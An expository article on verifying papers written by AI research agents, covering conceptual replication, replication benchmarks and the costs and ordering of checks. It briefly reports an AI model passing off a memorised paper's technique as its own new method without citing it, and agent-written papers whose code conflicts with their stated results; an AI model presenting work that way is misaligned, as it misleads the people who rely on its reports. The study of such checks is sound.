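One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The reviewer objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the five main personality traits and had used "a weak and potentially circular measure" of them. Both a rerun and a reimplementation would use the same traits and measure. A conceptual replication could instead draw traits at random from a long list and ask people to rate the model's replies.

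The agent had overturned one of its own claims by changing the experiment's design. It originally concluded that its method of steering a model was better than a rival method, but this no longer held when it gave the rival the same training budget. Rerunning the original comparison could have reproduced the result without correcting the unfair difference in training budgets.

The other question was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they worked poorly, and argued that no such signal would work well. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". No number of failed signals can prove the claim, because a single working one would refute it.

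Kirgis and colleagues later gave the same question to GPT-5.6 Sol, which tested its ideas on a dataset with a real shift instead of only artificial ones. It also reported a negative finding. Like the earlier experiments, these were too small to support a general conclusion, so the two negative findings together don't show that there is nothing to find. Their agreement doesn't amount to a successful conceptual replication, even though both the model and the data had changed.

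The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of their complaints, such as dense writing and lack of novelty, are unrelated to whether the claims are true.

### Testing published claims on new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can carry out such checks. It uses 39 claims from social and behavioural science that human teams had already tested on new data. The teams had set their criteria for a successful replication in advance, usually a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty claims met the criteria and 19 did not. The benchmark includes only studies with a simple criterion and complete materials, so these figures don't estimate how often published claims fail.

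An agent had to extract the claim and method from the paper, search for suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the criteria were met. Finding data was the hardest step. Of the 19 studies whose new data were available on the web, GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 12, but all of them for only three. Some of its other suggestions might have been usable, but they earned no credit on the benchmark.

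For the analysis, Nguyen and colleagues supplied the new data so that a failed search would not affect the later steps. When GPT-5 also had the human replicators' code, it reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of the 39 claims (76.9%). OpenAI's o3 agreed on 26, and GPT-5-mini on 19, which is no better than always giving the same answer. GPT-5's agreement fell when it had to write the analysis itself. These models are now old, so the relative difficulty of the tasks is probably more useful than the scores.

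ReplicatorBench mostly keeps the original method and changes the data. It can therefore expose a result that depended on one sample, but not a method that gives misleading results on every sample.

### Starting from the research question alone

An agent that receives a paper's research question but not its method has to design the experiment itself. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents this way on 30 papers about the behaviour of language models from leading machine-learning conferences. The agents received each paper's research question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but not its experimental design or conclusions. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is near the beginning or end.

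A language model split the agent's conclusions and the published findings into separate claims and compared them. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of the agent's claims that were correct with the share of published findings the agent recovered.

| Agent | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 46.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 41.9 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 37.9 |
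| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 31.9 |

The researchers made most of these runs in August 2025, so current agents would probably score much higher, but the kinds of failure are still informative. Most errors came from planning the experiment or drawing conclusions from it, rather than from writing or running the code. Results also varied widely between runs. On one task, Claude Code's three runs averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which means two runs scored 100 and one scored zero.

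Only 4.5% to 10.9% of the agents' incorrect claims were plausible findings that the original paper did not support. Almost two thirds of Claude Code's incorrect claims contradicted the published result.

An agent's test is not independent if the agent remembers the published answer. Wang and colleagues compared papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs and found that the models did not do consistently better on the older ones, though some groups contained only one or two papers. Memorization is still worth checking for, because Owen and Bye report that GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper behind the InnovationEval task in training. It built its supposedly new method from a partial version of that paper's technique without mentioning the source.

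### When the new experiment disagrees

The main objection to conceptual replication is that a failure may come from the new design rather than a problem with the original claim. A FIRE-Bench task on racial bias in medicine shows how this can happen. The original researchers removed every indication of race from clinical notes, added back a single label such as the patient's race, and compared a model's predictions across labels. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues about the patient's background, which could mask or distort the label's effect. All four agents scored 34.2 or less, and two scored zero in every run. Someone who saw only the agents' experiments might have doubted the published finding, even though the original design was better.

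Mistakes in the new experiment can have the same effect. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agent working on tables repeated its test with a second model and seemed to get the opposite result. It then checked the statistics and found an error.

The new experiment may also be too small. If the checker has only 500 new photographs, an accuracy near 92% has a standard error of 1.2 points, as large as the regulariser's claimed gain. Failing to find the gain would then be only weak evidence against the claim. Including a method already known to work, such as a standard regulariser, helps. If that shows no gain either, the experiment probably can't detect one.

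A good response to the objection is to run several experiments with different weaknesses. Suppose a new design misses a true effect 40% of the time and finds no effect 95% of the time when the claim is false. One failure is 0.95 / 0.4 ≈ 2.4 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If three such designs fail for unrelated reasons, three failures are about 13 times as likely (0.95³ / 0.4³). Three experiments that use the same small network don't give this benefit, because the network could make all three fail.

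The pattern of results can also narrow down the explanation. Suppose the checker of the regulariser paper starts close to the original experiment and moves further away:

| Experiment | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| original test images | 1.2 |
| new photographs of the same kinds of object, with the agent's saved networks | 0.4 |
| the new photographs, with a larger network trained from scratch | 0.3 |
| a text classifier | 0.0 |

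The result from the text classifier alone would have been hard to interpret, since the regulariser might work only for images or need a different λ for text. But the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.4 when only the test photographs change, so the architecture and the training can't have caused that drop. The agent may have chosen λ to suit the original test images, or the new photographs may differ in some important way. A third set of photographs, collected in the same way as the original set, would help to decide between these explanations. The small gain with the larger network suggests that the regulariser may still help a little with images.

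The original claim also has to be specific enough for an experiment to contradict it. The result for text counts against an abstract's claim that the regulariser benefits neural networks in general, but doesn't contradict a claim that it raises accuracy for image classifiers.

### Why this check cannot locate a coding fault

A checker can't compare a text classifier with the agent's script step by step, as they could with a reimplementation, because the classifier processes text instead of pixels and uses a different network. There is also no reason to expect it to reach 92.6% or show a gain of exactly 1.2. If it shows no gain, the checker won't know which line of the agent's script to inspect.

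Suppose the script penalises the first hidden layer while the paper specifies the last. A checker who builds a text classifier from the paper penalises the last layer and finds no gain. The agent never tested that penalty on images, so the checker can't tell whether it fails only for text or for images too. If the checker instead reuses the agent's function for R, the new experiment also penalises the first layer. It may show a gain, which would seem to support the paper's method even though neither experiment used it.

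New experiments can also support a correct claim without exposing faulty code behind the original result. If the regulariser helps, they will confirm it even if the 92.6% figure came from the wrong file. In the dispute over supercooled water, the Princeton group's repeated calculations strengthened its case but could not reveal where the fault was in the Berkeley program.

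## What each check costs, and in what order to run them

Each check misses faults that another would catch, so running all of them on every paper would be ideal, but anyone with a limited budget has to choose. A check requires people's time, fees for using language models, computing for the experiments, and work to obtain missing files. False alarms add work because someone has to look into each one before dismissing it.

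### Writing code is cheap

In April 2026, Kohler and colleagues reported what it cost an agent to reimplement one social-science paper from its description:

| Agent | Model fees per paper | Time | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-SWE-agent (GLM-5) | $0.93 | 24 min | 4.0 million |
| mini-SWE-agent (GPT-5.4) | $1.11 | 8 min | 2.3 million |
| OpenCode (GLM-5) | $2.10 | 24 min | 4.6 million |
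| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | $3.62 | 19 min | 4.1 million |
| OpenCode (GPT-5.4) | $7.54 | 35 min | 5.6 million |

The most expensive agent was also the most accurate. Individual coefficients varied a lot between runs, so a checker should budget for several runs, but five runs of that agent would cost only about $38.

These papers mostly report regressions, which usually run quickly. Codex with GPT-5.4 took about 12 minutes per paper in the same study. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (July 2026), the same agent and model took about 5 hours on one paper about neural networks that incorporate physical laws and about 7 hours on another. Training probably explains only part of the difference, because the agent also had to keep working until it had matched every result on its list.

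Model fees will probably keep falling. *The second half of harness design* (2026) reports that the price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

Reading a paper costs even less than reimplementing it. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (June 2026) used a model to screen 56,800 conference papers, and ruled out commercial models that would have cost more than $300 for the input, or about half a cent per paper. The model only had to answer simple questions, such as whether the authors had shared their code. Comparing a paper with a whole repository takes far more tokens.

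### Training runs and missing files

An agent can write a training script in minutes, but the network still takes as long to train as it did for the original author. In September 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues priced an hour on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, at $2 and limited each paper to 96 hours, or $192. That budget was for the smallest published experiment that supported the main claim. Repeating a paper's largest experiment could cost much more.

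It's also hard to know in advance how much computing a check will need. In one set of 100 estimates, only 20 could be taken directly from the papers, and the rest had to be worked out.

More computing doesn't help an agent that is stuck for another reason. On the papers that allowed the full 96 hours, the agents used 6.2% of the available time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Across all papers, failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget.

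Missing files cause some of the most avoidable failures. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI workflow to reanalyse 92 papers, and it completed 87% of them, including every paper whose data and code were accessible. A checker should open every link and data file before running any other check, especially for agent-written papers, since nearly half of the AutoSOTA repositories were missing something essential.

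Repairing a paper's files afterwards is expensive. *ReproBridge* (November 2026) turned 36 papers into packages that agents could rerun more easily, at $139.61 per paper in model fees. Each rerun then cost $11 to $18 less per paper, depending on the model, so a package would pay for itself after 8 to 13 reruns, not counting the cost of graphics processors, auditing or maintenance. That may be worthwhile for a paper that many people build on, but hardly for one that a single reader wants to check. An AI scientist that saved its seeds, software versions and outputs as it worked would probably avoid much of this expense.

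### Settling a mismatch takes a person

Agents are good at finding differences between two programs but much less reliable at determining who was at fault. In a later version of their paper, Kohler and colleagues had people check 53 differences that their system had identified as sources of wrong results. The annotators confirmed that 49 were meaningful, but accepted the system's explanation of who was at fault for only 33 of them. They rejected the explanation for six and were unsure about the other ten.

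Two of the annotators also judged the system's stated cause for the same 27 differences and agreed on only 13, largely because one of them answered "unsure" more often. The results also varied with the model used to assign causes. GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% of a larger set of differences to the reimplementing agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%. The human audit covered only four short papers, but it suggests that a second expert opinion won't always settle what caused a difference.

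Experts are also expensive. In August 2026, Falck and colleagues reported paying experts £150 per task, plus bonuses, to rank three or six attempts to recreate a figure, which is £25 to £50 per attempt before bonuses. Each attempt had used at most one hour on a seventh of an H200 processor, which would cost about 30 cents at the H100 price above.

Simpler checks need less of a person's time. Hicsonmez and colleagues (September 2026) asked five experienced reviewers to recompute metrics from saved predictions, which took about 5 minutes with a short script and 45 to 60 minutes with a longer one. In *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025), a college student reproduced the experiments in a paper on clustering in about an hour, using a notebook that an AI system had prepared.

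Reruns used to take a lot of manual labour. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a large project that needed 347 researchers for 110 social-science papers, or about three per paper. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil article introducing CORE-Bench, put the total labour at millions of expert hours a year but gave no source.

### When checking costs more than writing

An agent can now produce a paper for less than it costs to have someone read it carefully. Zhang and colleagues reported in May 2026 that their 117 papers cost about $1,000, or $9 each. An hour of a checker's time at $50 costs more than five times as much.

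The gap can be larger in social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (June 2026) describes HLER, an AI system that produces a study in 20 to 25 minutes for $0.80 to $1.50 in model fees. Reimplementing one with Kohler and colleagues' best agent would cost at least five times as much. Testing whether a result holds under other reasonable choices costs even more. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (November 2026), agents did this for ten management papers, with a median of $56 and 3.2 hours of agent time per paper. Costs ranged from $28 to $96.

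Checking is cheaper than writing when the author ran many experiments that never reached the paper. Zhang and colleagues compare their $9 with about $1,040 per paper for FARS, an automated research system that used far more computing power. A checker has to repeat only the experiments reported in a FARS paper, which may be a small share of those the system ran.

A $9 paper can still be worth checking. The amount worth spending depends on what someone plans to do with the result, and a team about to spend $50,000 on a method could easily justify a $200 check. The difficulty is who pays. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes verification as a public good with private costs, because the person who finds that a result is wrong pays for the check while everyone benefits from knowing.

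### Cost per fault found

The cheapest check per paper is not always the cheapest way to find faults. A better measure is

cost per fault found = c / (p × d)

where c is the cost of checking one paper, p is the share of papers with the fault, and d is the share of those faults that the check detects. Suppose a model charges $1 to compare a paper with its code. If 30% of papers have a conflict and the model finds 82% of them, each one costs 1 / (0.3 × 0.82) ≈ $4.

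That leaves out the person who looks into the alarms. The full cost per paper is

c = m + a × h

where m is the cost of running the check, a is the share of papers that raise an alarm, and h is the cost of settling one. If the model also flags 24% of the papers without a conflict, then a = 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.24 ≈ 0.41. At $50 per alarm, c is about $22 and each conflict found costs about $88. Nearly all of that pays for the person.

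The cost of finding a mismatch between paper and files also depends on which agent wrote the papers. Zhang and colleagues found a mismatch in 5% of Codex's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, finding one would cost about $350 among Codex's papers and $56 among Kimi Code's.

Now suppose the checker runs three checks in sequence and stops work on a paper at the first confirmed fault. The expected cost per paper is

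C = c₁ + q₁c₂ + q₁q₂c₃

where q₁ is the share of papers that pass the first check, and q₂ is the share of those that also pass the second. An early check that removes many faulty papers saves money on every later one.

Suppose checks A and B cost c_A and c_B per paper and confirm a fault in shares s_A and s_B of papers. If the checker runs the second check only when the first confirms no fault, the average cost per paper is c_A + (1 − s_A)c_B with A first and c_B + (1 − s_B)c_A with B first. A should therefore go first if c_A / s_A is less than c_B / s_B, meaning that it has the lower cost per fault found. This assumes that each check's cost and the share of faults it finds are the same whether it runs first or second. In practice, one check removes faults that the other would have found, so the checker should recalculate after each step.

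### One hundred agent-written papers

Suppose a checker has 100 papers like the one about the regulariser, each with ten training runs. Some inputs come from published studies and the rest are guesses:

| Input | Value | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| papers whose code conflicts with the text | 30 | published: 28 of 96 in the ReAgent audit |
| other papers with a number the code does not produce | 10 | assumed |
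| reading the paper against the code | finds 82% of conflicts; flags 24% of other papers | published: ReAgent's static stage |
| rerun | finds 90% of wrong numbers; flags 5% of other papers | assumed |
| reimplementation | finds 80% of both faults; fails to match for 30% of sound papers | assumed |
| model fees per paper | $1 to read, $2 to rerun, $8 to reimplement | the $8 is Kohler and colleagues' highest figure, rounded; the others assumed |
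| training per paper | 20 H100-hours at $2, or $40 | price from Salunkhe and colleagues; hours assumed |
| settling an alarm | $50 after reading or rerunning, $150 after reimplementing | assumed: one hour or three, at $50 an hour |

Assume also that the person settles every alarm correctly. The checker reads each paper against its code, reruns the papers that pass, and reimplements those that pass again:

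| Step | Papers checked | Alarms | Faults found | Cost | Cost per fault found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| read | 100 | 42 | 25 | $2,200 | $88 |
| rerun | 75 | 12 | 9 | $3,750 | $417 |
| reimplement | 66 | 23 | 5 | $6,618 | $1,324 |
| all three | | 77 | 39 | $12,568 | $322 |

Reimplementation costs so much per fault here only because the earlier steps have already found most of the faults. If the checker reimplements all 100 papers first, that step finds 32 faults for $12,300, or $384 each. Reading then finds five more, and rerunning finds another two. This order finds the same 39 faults but raises the total cost to $16,264.

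In the cheaper sequence, people cost $6,150, training costs $5,640, and model fees are $778. Free models would therefore reduce the total by only 6%. Better models could save far more by raising fewer false alarms.

Most of the remaining savings come from reimplementing fewer papers. If someone plans to build on only 20 of the 66 papers that pass the first two checks, reimplementing just those costs about $2,000 instead of $6,618, which reduces the total from $12,568 to about $7,960. Those reimplementations would find only one or two of the last five faults, but the others would be in papers that nobody plans to use.

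Stopping at the first confirmed fault makes sense when screening many papers, but less so when someone wants to use a particular paper. A misreported number of training epochs, for example, may not affect the claim, so the checker should correct the text and keep checking.

### Whether to reimplement before opening the code

The main argument for reimplementing first is that it keeps the check independent of the supplied code. Even if training were free, reimplementing first would cost $9,744 in the example, compared with $6,928 for reading first, because reimplementation raises so many alarms that take hours to resolve.

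A team can usually get both independence and the lower cost by having one agent read and rerun the code while another, which never sees the code or the first agent's notes, writes the new program. The team should finalise the written description before anyone opens the repository. Otherwise, someone who sees that the script penalises the first hidden layer might "correct" the description to match, and the new program would then repeat the script's behaviour instead of exposing the conflict.

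The agent that reruns the code shouldn't see the paper's results, because it might copy them. A third agent should therefore compare the paper's text with the code.

Reimplementing first is better when one person has to do both checks, since that person can't forget the code after reading it. It's also the obvious choice when the code is missing or the rerun is blocked. If only one paper is being checked and an expensive decision depends on it, the extra work of reimplementing early may be too small to matter.

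### Cheaper partial checks

Using fewer seeds is an easy way to save on training, but it can make the check useless. For the regulariser paper, the tolerance for the gain depends on the number of seeds as follows, if accuracy varies between seeds as much as before and each training run costs $4:

| Checker's seeds per condition | Training cost | Tolerance for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $16 | 1.30 points |
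| 3 | $24 | 0.73 points |
| 5 | $40 | 0.53 points |
| 10 | $80 | 0.41 points |

With two seeds, the tolerance is larger than the claimed gain of 1.2 points, so a rerun that found no gain at all would count as a match. Using three seeds costs $8 more and is at least enough to distinguish the claimed gain from zero. Going beyond ten helps little, because the agent's averages come from only five seeds, so the tolerance can't fall below about 0.32.

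Checking only one table saves work at every stage, but it misses faults in the others. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' study averaged 4.6 tables and 107 coefficients, and each extra coefficient is another chance for a false alarm. Someone deciding whether to use a method should pick the table behind its main claim. Random picks are better for estimating how reliable an AI scientist is, because the AI may have taken more care over the main table.

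Using a smaller model or dataset can cut the cost of training from hundreds of dollars to a few, but the checker then usually can't compare the result with the published number.

Recomputing the tables from saved predictions needs no training. At $50 an hour, the 5 to 60 minutes that Hicsonmez and colleagues measured would cost about $4 to $50. This check finds averaging and copying errors but can't show where the predictions came from. It may be the only check anyone will pay for on a $9 paper that nobody plans to build on.
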